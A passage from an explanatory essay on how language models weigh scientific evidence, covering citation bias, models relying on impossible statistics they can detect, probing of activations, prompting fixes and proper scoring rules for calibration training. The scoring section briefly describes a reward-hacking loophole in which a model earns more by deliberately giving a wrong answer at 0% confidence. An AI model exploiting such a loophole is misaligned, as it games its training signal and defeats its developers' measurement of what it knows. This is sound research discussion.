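Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citation counts for 80 papers whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate in three large projects covering psychology, economics and general science. The papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than those that replicated. Experts who bet on the replication results beforehand predicted them well, so there was evidence about which papers were reliable, but the citation counts didn't reflect it.

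*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* is less alarming. It concludes that citations don't predict whether a study will replicate, in either direction. If so, a high citation count has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Evidence from medicine is more limited. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies, but only 24 had a replication that met its criteria.

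Researchers do cite studies less after failed replications, though the decline is slow. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers and estimated that a published failure reduced citations by an average of 14% over 14 years. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations to the failed studies they examined mentioned the failure.

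This creates a problem for a model that answers from retrieved papers. If a search finds five later papers that cite a failed study, and each has a 12% chance of mentioning the failure, there is about a 53% chance that none of them does (0.88⁵). The model would then have five apparent endorsements and no warning. Ignoring duplicates wouldn't help, because all five papers are different. The model would have to check whether any of them had tested the finding again.

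### Do models favour highly cited papers?

When language models suggest references from memory, they tend to choose papers that are already highly cited. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the references in 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. The real papers it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The preference remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 behaved similarly.

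Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study across many fields, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers. Fewer than half of its suggestions matched a paper in their database. Of those that did, about 90% were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the references that the human authors chose.

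These results probably reflect memory more than judgement. A model is more likely to recall a famous paper's title and authors correctly, and the researchers could look up citation counts only for suggestions that existed. Algaba and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the model's real suggestions with an equal number of the most-cited references in each paper, and the gap remained. The result also depends on which papers the suggestions are compared with. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked models for the key literature in fields such as artificial intelligence. Their suggestions had fewer citations than the real key papers, though the models still favoured highly cited work.

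Models that can search for papers don't need to remember them, but they may still choose the same few. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, titles and abstracts from 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. They hid the citation counts and journals, made up the authors' names and shuffled the years. Each time, a model saw 30 random papers and could cite at most ten.

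If the models had chosen at random, the 12 most-cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. They received between 23% and 30%, depending on the model. Every model never cited at least two papers, and one never cited 20, although each paper appeared about 30 times. Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no detectable shared preference. But one expert completed 41 of their 53 lists, and nearly random choices aren't necessarily better.

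The models tended to prefer papers about core methods and theory to papers about applications. Alemohammad and colleagues do not establish whether the models had learned researchers' citation habits or had independently developed similar criteria for what makes a paper citable. Rewording the abstracts made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on memorised phrases, but they could still have recognised the papers from their content. Nobody checked whether the favoured papers were more accurate.

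Models from different companies also chose similar papers. Even the best mixture of the 11 models kept about 55% of the average model's excess concentration. If three companies' models pick the same studies as the most important, their agreement therefore does not amount to three independent opinions.

Retractions would be a stricter test of whether a model puts evidence ahead of popularity, because a journal has formally withdrawn the paper. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that researchers cite papers significantly less after retraction. The experiments on models' references measured which papers models choose, but didn't test whether a model stops using a paper after its retraction. Many texts may cite a paper without mentioning its retraction because they were written earlier, and a search may return an old copy without the notice. An AI research assistant would need to check whether each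 paper has been retracted instead of relying on its memory or on other papers.

### What frequency in training rewards

A language model's first stage of training rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If a share fᵢ of the passages in a given context continue in a particular way, and the model gives that continuation a probability of qᵢ, its average loss is

**loss = −Σ fᵢ log qᵢ**

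The loss is lowest when each qᵢ equals fᵢ, so the best prediction matches how often people write each continuation. Suppose the training text contained only the 636 supportive and 21 critical citations from Greenberg's network, with nothing else to tell them apart. The best prediction would give the supportive view a probability of about 97%, although six of the ten papers with primary data weakened or refuted it. If other authors copied the supportive statements another thousand times, the best prediction would favor that view even more strongly.

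But models don't have to favor the most common claim. A model can predict text better by learning that reviews, laboratory reports and advertisements tend to make different claims. Learning these differences could help it distinguish reliable claims from popular ones. Developers then train the model further to answer questions well, and this can change which claim it gives.

The citation experiments offer some indirect evidence that frequency affects what a model remembers. In the machine learning study, Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4's suggestions with the hidden references they were meant to replace. The hidden references had the most citations when GPT-4 named a paper from the original reference list, fewer when it named another real paper, and the fewest when it invented one. Widely cited papers appear in more reference lists, so GPT-4 had probably seen them more often. Algaba and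 colleagues also point to models' difficulty with rarely mentioned facts and the uneven coverage of science in training data as possible causes.

This falls well short of showing that repetition makes a model treat a claim as true. A model can recall that a paper exists without treating its conclusion as true. Famous papers also differ from obscure ones in age, importance and how much they are discussed. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text that repeats a false claim a different number of times for each model, keep the independent evidence the same, and compare their answers.

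If frequent claims do shape a model's prior, retrieved documents may not fully correct it. Naphade compared ten Llama and Qwen models and found that larger ones generally changed their probabilities less when they received documents. The fitted trend implies that the average change is about a third smaller for a model with 70 billion parameters than for one with 1 billion, though individual models varied widely. This resistance to change is useful when the prior rests on many independent observations, but it makes the model harder to correct with a better study when the prior comes from one claim that many people copied.

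## Why does a model that can spot weak evidence still rely on it?

A model can identify a flaw when asked about it and still give the flawed source full weight when answering a different question. In Yun and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always recognised spin, but spin still swayed it more than it swayed clinicians. A model that detects a flaw but ignores it needs a better way to use what it has already worked out, rather than the extra knowledge or fuller documents that would help a model that can't detect the flaw.

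### An impossible confidence interval

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested models on invented workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number. In one thread, an investment team wants to know what percentage of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner and one of the customers put it at 45%, and a bank puts it at 48%. An analyst who has studied 2,400 accounts over 18 months says 75%. The model must give a single estimate.

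Pradhan and Goley rewrote the analyst's message in several ways. The barest version gave only the estimate. Another described the method, and a third added a plausible 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. The version that mattered most kept the same method but gave an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which 2,400 accounts cannot produce. For a percentage p measured in n accounts,

**95% interval ≈ p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

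Here that is about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would take about eight million accounts.

Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model followed the analyst with a source preference index:

**index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)**

The other three sources average 46%. A model that answers 46% scores 0, one that answers 75% scores 1, and one that answers 70% scores 24 ÷ 29, or 0.83.

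When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a sound method moved the models' estimates a long way towards the analyst's figure, and adding valid statistics moved them further. Adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% as much extra movement, averaged over six models and three scenarios. It should have produced none, because an interval that cannot be right is no reason to trust the analyst's figure more.

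When Pradhan and Goley showed the six models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. This figure counts only reviews that named the specific flaw, because the models also criticised every valid message.

### Where the flaw was easy to see

The 74% combines three scenarios that differ a lot in difficulty. In the marketing scenario, the analyst compares seven regions that had an advertisement with seven that didn't, and reports a P value of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the real split with all the possible ones can't give a P value below 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003. In the public health scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two noisy measures of infection, although the noise should limit it to about 0.75.

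The table shows how often three of the models caught each flaw in isolation, and the analyst's share of influence in the full thread. That share reflects how far the estimate moved when the analyst's figure switched between high and low, compared with how far it moved when each other source's figure did. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%.

| Scenario and model | Flaw caught alone | Share: method only | Share: valid statistics | Share: impossible statistics |
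|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Customers, Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Customers, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Marketing, Opus 4.5 | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Marketing, Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Marketing, GPT-5.4 | 23% | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Public health, Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Public health, Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
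| Public health, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

In the customer scenario, these three models gave the impossible interval almost no extra credit, so they did act on the flaw to some extent. Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 gave it between half and two-thirds of the credit they gave valid statistics. The marketing results mostly show that models couldn't recognize the flaw, since they rarely caught it even when asked.

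Public health is the clearest case of a model recognising a flaw but not acting on it. Opus and Sonnet nearly always caught the inflated correlation when they saw it in isolation, yet the analyst had more influence when reporting it than when reporting the valid one. This flaw is also the most debatable. Published correlations for such data reach about 0.87, so 0.75 can't be a hard limit, and 0.97 is implausible but not impossible. A reader who missed the problem would take 0.97 as a sign of a better model.

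Relying on the analyst can be sensible even after noticing a bad interval. The analyst may have counted the customers correctly and then used the wrong formula for the interval, and none of the other sources describes a method. But the error should at least make the analyst less credible. In the customer scenario, Opus did treat the analyst as less credible when Pradhan and Goley asked which source it would rely on most. It chose the analyst 94% of the time when the message described only the method, 98% with the valid interval and 52% with the impossible one. Given the same thread, Opus therefore penalised the flaw more heavily when asked about credibility than when asked for an estimate.

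The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the flaw too. In the customer scenario, Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in 29% of cases and Opus in 15%. In those cases, Sonnet still endorsed the analyst 48% of the time and Opus 65%. In one case, Sonnet wrote that "something seems off" about the interval, then gave the analyst significant weight and proposed an estimate close to the analyst's. A language model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with a human on whether the reasoning questioned the statistics (kappa 0.46). The reasoning may also be incomplete, since Opus rarely mentioned the flaw in a scenario where the flaw clearly affected its estimates.

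### Telling models to check

Pradhan and Goley then tried three additions to the prompt. Telling models to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced Sonnet's index by 0.15 for impossible statistics and by 0.17 for valid ones, so Sonnet became more sceptical of both but no better at telling them apart. The third addition was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw used in the experiment and told the model to give less weight to any source that failed. This table gives the index before and after adding the checklist, calculated from the changes Pradhan and Goley report.

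| Model | Valid: before | Impossible: before | Valid: with checklist | Impossible: with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The checklist widened the gap between how much models relied on valid statistics and on impossible ones in all six models. GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 on impossible statistics and only 0.04 on valid ones, which is fairly selective. Pradhan and Goley nevertheless conclude that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because every model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. That is true of Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, but Haiku relied very slightly less on impossible statistics and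 more on valid ones. The checklist is still a poor remedy, because it requires someone to know the flaws in advance, it made Opus and Sonnet rely a good deal less on valid statistics, and it made Qwen and OLMo rely more on impossible ones.

### Inside the network

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 to find out what the models represent internally. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to predict whether an example has a given property. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

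Pradhan and Goley trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed by learning details of a single thread. A probe for whether the analyst's method suited the question scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the models read the analyst's message alone, probes for whether the statistics were possible averaged 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley infer that the models encode the validity of the statistics when they review one message and suppress it when they combine several.

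The probe results don't fully support that. Pradhan and Goley got the higher averages by counting consistently wrong probes as successes, because those probes still separated the two groups. Probes trained on public health ranked every example in the other two scenarios backwards, which wouldn't happen if they detected impossible statistics. They may instead have detected long decimals, since the impossible versions had more digits in the customer and marketing scenarios but not in public health. Some information about the flaw also remained in the full thread. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on the customer scenario scored 0.995.

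They also used causal tracing, which tests whether part of the input affects the answer. They scrambled the network's representation of the analyst's description, which changed the estimate, and then restored the original values one layer at a time:

**recovery = (estimate after restoring − scrambled estimate) ÷ (original estimate − scrambled estimate)**

The "estimate" here is the first digit that the model was likely to write. When the analyst was alone, restoring the description in the lower layers recovered much of the original answer, and the pattern was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the description barely mattered, which is partly inevitable because the model would give a similar estimate whatever the analyst wrote.

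These results fit the behaviour of Qwen, which gave valid and impossible statistics almost the same weight. They are weaker evidence about Opus and GPT-5.4, whose activations Pradhan and Goley couldn't examine. The researchers also traced Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the tracing can't show what happens while a model reasons.

### Track records that models recognise but don't use

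Detecting an impossible interval takes some calculation. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) removed that difficulty by stating each source's track record outright. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and tested 13 models on them. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about which cabinet holds a binder. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in only four of eight.

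In one request, they asked which observer had the better record. In a separate request, they asked which location the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged:

**effect of swapping = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it**

When there are only two possible answers, an observer who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the two locations don't otherwise differ, a reader should always side with the better observer, and the effect should be 100 percentage points.

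| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

These figures come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Failure to recognise the better record can't explain the low effects, because the effect was still 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5 27B had identified the better record both times.

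Recognition was shallower than the percentages suggest, though, because a model can pick the larger of two numbers without reliably grasping either record. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.5 27B never said so, although "equal" was one of the options. In a related test, it gave both observers' exact scores only 54.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 recognised two equally good records in 4.3% of cases, while GPT-6 Sol did so in 99%.

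The models that didn't change their answers could also be defended. Each scenario includes a trusted record of the situation a few hours earlier. A reader who thought the binder was more than seven times as likely to have stayed put as to have been moved could reasonably go by that record, whichever observer was better. Zhang and colleagues therefore set no correct answer for these questions. But Qwen3.5 27B's choices also shifted by 44 points when the same information appeared in a different order, and no belief about whether the binder had been moved would justify that shift.

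Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models without step-by-step reasoning but used each provider's own settings for the commercial models. This difference may explain some of the gap between GPT-6 Sol and the Qwen models.

### When one cue leaves no room for another

GPT-6 Sol appears to be the best at weighing sources' track records and GPT-5.4 one of the worst, but the order seems to reverse when it comes to weighing whether reports are independent. Zhang and colleagues varied the sources' track records, the quality of the evidence, and whether the reports came from separate original observations or a single shared one. Separate observations changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7.

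GPT-6 Sol had almost no room to show an effect here. In this part of the test, both sources were right either seven times in eight or four times in eight, and the difference between good and poor records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points. It therefore chose one answer at least 94.3% of the time with good records and at most 5.7% of the time with poor ones. The average effect of any other cue can't exceed what is left:

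**largest possible effect of another cue = 100 − 94.3 = 5.7 points**

Ignoring independence in this test may be correct. Two sources that are right half the time provide no evidence, whether or not they are independent. If the sources have good records, one observation gives odds of 7 to 1 and two independent ones give 49 to 1, starting from even odds. Both favour the same answer, so a perfect reader who had to choose between two options would show no effect of independence.

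GPT-5.4's 70.2 points look less impressive because it responded to independence almost as strongly when the sources were no more accurate than chance as when they were reliable. It apparently treated two independent reports as convincing regardless of how accurate the sources were.

A separate test supports this reading of GPT-6 Sol. Two messengers passed on either the same observation or two separate ones, and the difference changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. GPT-6 Sol can therefore sometimes take into account whether reports are independent. Such tests would be more informative if they asked for a probability instead of a choice, because an increase in the odds from 7:1 to 49:1 would then appear as a rise from 87.5% to 98%.

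### Restating the facts and adding a principle

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use what they had recognised. They added text just before the final question and again measured the effect of swapping the track records, this time over all 500 scenarios.

| Text added to the prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
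| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The weighting principle was an instruction to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, and not to count repeated reports of the same observation as separate support. It did not specify which answer to choose.

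Repeating facts already in the prompt made the two larger models use them more, and the principle added another 39 to 47 points. Organising the facts without the principle barely changed the use of track records. The smallest model didn't respond to track records under any condition, but the principle raised its response to independent observations from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

A larger effect shows that the models followed the principle, but not that they weighed the evidence well, since telling them to consider a worthless cue might also have increased its influence. Here, however, the cue is a good one, and the models still answered correctly every time a trusted record settled the question. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the principle without the organised facts, so the two may only work together.

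This prompt succeeded more clearly than Pradhan and Goley's checklist, probably because the model had less to do. The scenarios state that an observer was right seven times out of eight, so the model only has to use that number. Under the checklist, the model has to work out that an interval is too narrow, and a mistake can make it distrust a sound source. Reading a real trial is usually closer to the checklist task, since papers rarely state how biased they are.

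### Evidence grades in a model's activations

A model's activations might contain a better judgement of the evidence than its answers do. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested this in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using 20,611 short medical claims, each with one of four evidence grades from high to very low. The study used a probe to try to read each claim's grade from the model's activations, and separately asked the model to state the grade.

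The probes reached a median AUROC of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the median probe gave the right grade 47% of the time. When asked directly, the models gave the right grade 22.2% of the time with no examples and 21.8% with eight, no better than guessing among four options.

Tayebi Arasteh's controls considerably weaken the conclusion that the models represent the strength of evidence internally but don't report it. A classifier that only counted words and word fragments in the claims scored 78.9, better than any of the probes, and adding the activations to the word counts did not improve the result for any of the 22 models. The signal therefore came largely from certain words that tend to appear in claims with certain grades.

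The grades came from three systems, and probes trained on two of them scored only 52.0 on the third, about chance. A general sense of evidence strength should have carried over at least partly. The smallest model also gave the best probe result, which would be surprising if the ability improved as models became more capable. Tayebi Arasteh then pushed the activations of six models along the direction associated with higher grades, but this changed how certain their answers sounded no more than pushing in a random direction did.

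The failure to state the grades is also weaker evidence than it looks. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automated database of trial reports. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by an automated risk-of-bias score and graded the best group as moderate, the middle as low and the worst as very low. The models saw only a short claim from each report, and a systematic reviewer couldn't have rated a trial's risk of bias from one sentence about its result either.

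The probes had an advantage too, since they learned from 14,425 graded claims, while the models were given at most eight. The probes could learn, for example, that "low" was the most common grade. Always answering "low" would have been right for 48.5% of the test claims, slightly more often than the median probe. A fairer test would give models the full trial reports and a clear definition of each grade, then compare their ratings with those of trained reviewers.

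### Three explanations

One explanation is that models respond to surface cues of rigour. In most published text, detailed methods and precise statistics accompany better research, so a model could learn to trust research that looks rigorous without checking the numbers. This fits the public health scenario, where an implausibly high correlation gave the analyst more influence. But when the analyst used sophisticated methods that didn't suit the question, most models gave the message little more weight than a bare estimate. They may have recognised the mismatch, or they may have missed concrete details such as the 18 months of data. Surface cues also can't explain why models ignored plainly stated track records in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, where neither source looked more rigorous.

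A second explanation is **habits from post-training**, the stages in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. People who rate answers may reward confident use of statistics, and training on maths problems teaches a model to reason from the numbers it is given without checking whether they are possible. Pradhan and Goley compared four versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages. The table shows how much more weight each version gave to a suitable method than to an unsuitable one, and to valid statistics than to impossible ones.

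| Stage of OLMo 3 | Suitable minus unsuitable method | Valid minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Learning from preferred answers | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

OLMo already had the weakness after the first stage of post-training, so learning from people's preferences didn't create it, and the later stages hardly reduced it. Without results for OLMo before post-training, we can't tell whether the weakness began in the first stage or earlier. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, two models from the same developer, differed by 94 points in their use of track records, which suggests that this behavior can change. Post-training may not explain the difference, because the models' size, reasoning and training data may also have changed.

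The third explanation is that **models use the skill only when directly prompted to**. Models caught the impossible interval when asked to review it, Opus penalised the analyst more when asked about credibility, and the Qwen models used track records once the prompt told them to. This explanation accounts for the most results. It also fits Mo and colleagues' finding that models rarely questioned trials of bowling balls and mustard gas.

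*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) helps narrow down what makes a model check without being asked. Four small and medium-sized models received maths problems with an unsupported statement added to the question. One problem mentions 14 items but no price. When the added statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total in dollars because the problem gave no financial information. When the statement was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model answered $42. Across the four models, a usable statement like this one lowered the rate at which they reported the missing information by 8 to 30 percentage points. The models seem to check when something is missing, but much less when an unsupported number lets them finish the task.

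Madiraju acknowledges that this habit can be harmless. A person who writes "given that Jones sells each for $3" may be setting a condition, and a helpful assistant should accept it. The habit becomes harmful when the number comes from a retrieved document, because nobody has asked the model to assume that the document is right.

Models sometimes catch flaws without being warned. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one valid and one physically impossible version. Three recent models rejected the impossible version in 78 of 90 replies. A contradiction in an engineering problem may stop the calculation from working, whereas a model can still produce an estimate when a confidence interval is impossible.

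### The cost of asking

Asking models to check for flaws every time might help them use this skill, but it can also cause false alarms. Yang and Wang retested four models after adding "flawed" as a possible answer and asking them to name the defect. Three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Madiraju told one small model to decide whether to answer, ask for more information or reject the question before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

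Systematic reviewers avoid part of this problem by judging each trial's flaws before they combine the results. An AI research assistant could do the same by reviewing each study in a separate request, then combining the studies under a stated rule, as GRADE does. Giving the model its earlier verdicts without such a rule may not be enough, since spin still swayed the models in Yun and colleagues' study after the models were given their own verdicts on it.

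The separate review also has to distinguish flawed studies from sound ones. Suppose it flags 90% of seriously flawed studies and 30% of sound ones, and one study in five is seriously flawed. Out of 100 studies, it would flag 18 flawed ones and 24 sound ones, so most of the flagged studies would be sound. All six models in Pradhan and Goley's isolated test criticised everything. When a reviewer does that, a flag is equally likely for a flawed study and a sound one (a likelihood ratio of 1), and only the specific reason it gives can help separate them. If the reason is that an interval is 50 times too narrow, someone can check it with a line of arithmetic.

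## Can a model be trained to weigh evidence in a calibrated way?

Checklists and separate reviews work around a model's habits. Training could change those habits, but only if developers can score how well a model weighed the evidence. Marking answers right or wrong doesn't measure this, because a model that gave a true claim a 51% probability and one that gave it 99% both count as right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that rewarding models this way encourages them to guess when they are uncertain.

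### Scoring a probability

The Brier score uses the stated probability itself. Let q be the probability a model gives a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false:

**Brier score = (q − y)²**

Lower is better. If the claim is true with probability p, the average score is

**p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²**

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. If 70% of similar claims are true, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while 50% scores 0.25 and 100% scores 0.30.

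Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Some reasonable-looking rules lack it, such as the distance between q and y. Under that rule, a forecast of 70% would average 0.42 on the same claims and a forecast of 100% would average 0.30, so training would teach the model to overstate its confidence. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score.

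*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies proper scoring to question answering. The model gives an answer and its confidence q, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

**reward = c − (q − c)²**

Under a reward of 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty, a model that is right with probability p and reports that probability earns p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, a model can sometimes earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. A model that is 50% sure would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this loophole, which the Brier score closes because its penalty never exceeds 1. The loophole doesn't exist when someone else chooses the claim, so either score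 can train a model to judge a given hypothesis.

### Measuring one update

A final probability mixes the model's prior with its reading of the evidence. To separate them, researchers can measure the weight of evidence, which is the change in the log odds after each new result. The usual unit is the deciban:

**weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)**

If a study raises a model's belief from 40% to 60%, the odds go from 0.67 to 1.5. This increase by a factor of 2.25, or 3.5 decibans, is the likelihood ratio the model implicitly gave the study. A rise from 1% to 2.2% is also about 3.5 decibans, so the measure can compare models that start from very different priors. Because decibans add, two independent studies of this strength should together move belief by 7 decibans, from 40% to 77%.

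### 96,000 biological hypotheses

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used both measures in the largest test of this kind. Its dataset, EDB-Bio, has 32,000 training hypotheses and 2,000 test hypotheses in each of three areas of biology. The hypotheses are about whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells, whether cancer cells need a particular gene to grow, and whether a genetic variant is associated with a trait. For each one, the model receives up to 16 related results and estimates the probability that a further, unseen experiment supports the hypothesis.

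One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model is given six results. Encorafenib lowered the gene's activity by about 28% in lung cancer cells and raised it by about 45% in skin cancer cells. A different drug had no clear effect in the stomach cells, and the other three results involve unrelated drugs and cell lines. In the hidden experiment, encorafenib raised the gene's activity by more than 41% and the rise was statistically significant, which meets the criteria for supporting the hypothesis.

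Igoe and colleagues tested two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also trained three versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 30B and called them Ibis0. Two versions write a probability, one immediately and one after reasoning, and they trained both with a reward based on the Brier score. The third, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text, and they trained it with the logarithmic score.

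| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 | 0.192 |
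| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 | 0.171 |

AUROC here measures how well a model ranks supported hypotheses above unsupported ones. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model states and how often hypotheses with that probability were supported. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were so far off that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better.

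The models' main error was to give probabilities that were too low. This may be less of a failure than it looks, because Igoe and colleagues selected the hypotheses so that half were supported. In the raw data, only about 9% of drug measurements show a significant effect, and cancer cells need the tested gene about 10% of the time. A model that starts at a probability of 10% and reaches 20% after reading the evidence would reach 69% from the same evidence if it started at 50%. Opus 5's scores in each area fit this explanation. It did worse than the constant forecast on drugs (0.338) and cancer genes (0.292), where positive results are rare, but better on genetic variants (0.202), where the source catalogue contains mostly positive results.

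The last column of the table also suggests that poor calibration hid some of the useful information in the models' probabilities. Igoe and colleagues shifted and stretched each model's log odds to fit half of the test hypotheses in an area, then scored the adjusted probabilities on the other half. This closed about 70% of the gap between Opus 5 and the Ibis0 classifier, but it requires hypotheses with known answers from the same area. Telling the models to assume a 50% prior needs no such data, but improved calibration only modestly and made the rankings worse.

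### Too low overall, too strong each time

The models that gave low probabilities also overreacted to individual results. A model can make both errors because its final probability depends on where it starts as well as how far it updates. Suppose a model starts at 10% when the right prior is 50%, and is given a result that should double the odds. If it quadruples them instead, it ends at 31%, far below the correct 67%, even though it gave the result twice the correct weight in decibans.

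To measure overreaction, Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update with how much the actual odds of support differed after updates of that size. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and 0.5 means they were twice as large as they should have been. Every model's slope was below 1. Untrained Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13 when it answered immediately, so its updates were about eight times too large. Training raised the slope to 0.89. The classifier, which had the best Brier score, reached only 0.41.

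Some of the apparent overreaction is noise. A model that writes slightly different probabilities each time will seem to update even when the evidence had no effect, which lowers the slope. Noise can't explain the classifier's result, because the classifier always gives the same number for the same input. The 0.89 figure excludes the 68% of results after which that version of Ibis0 left its probability unchanged.

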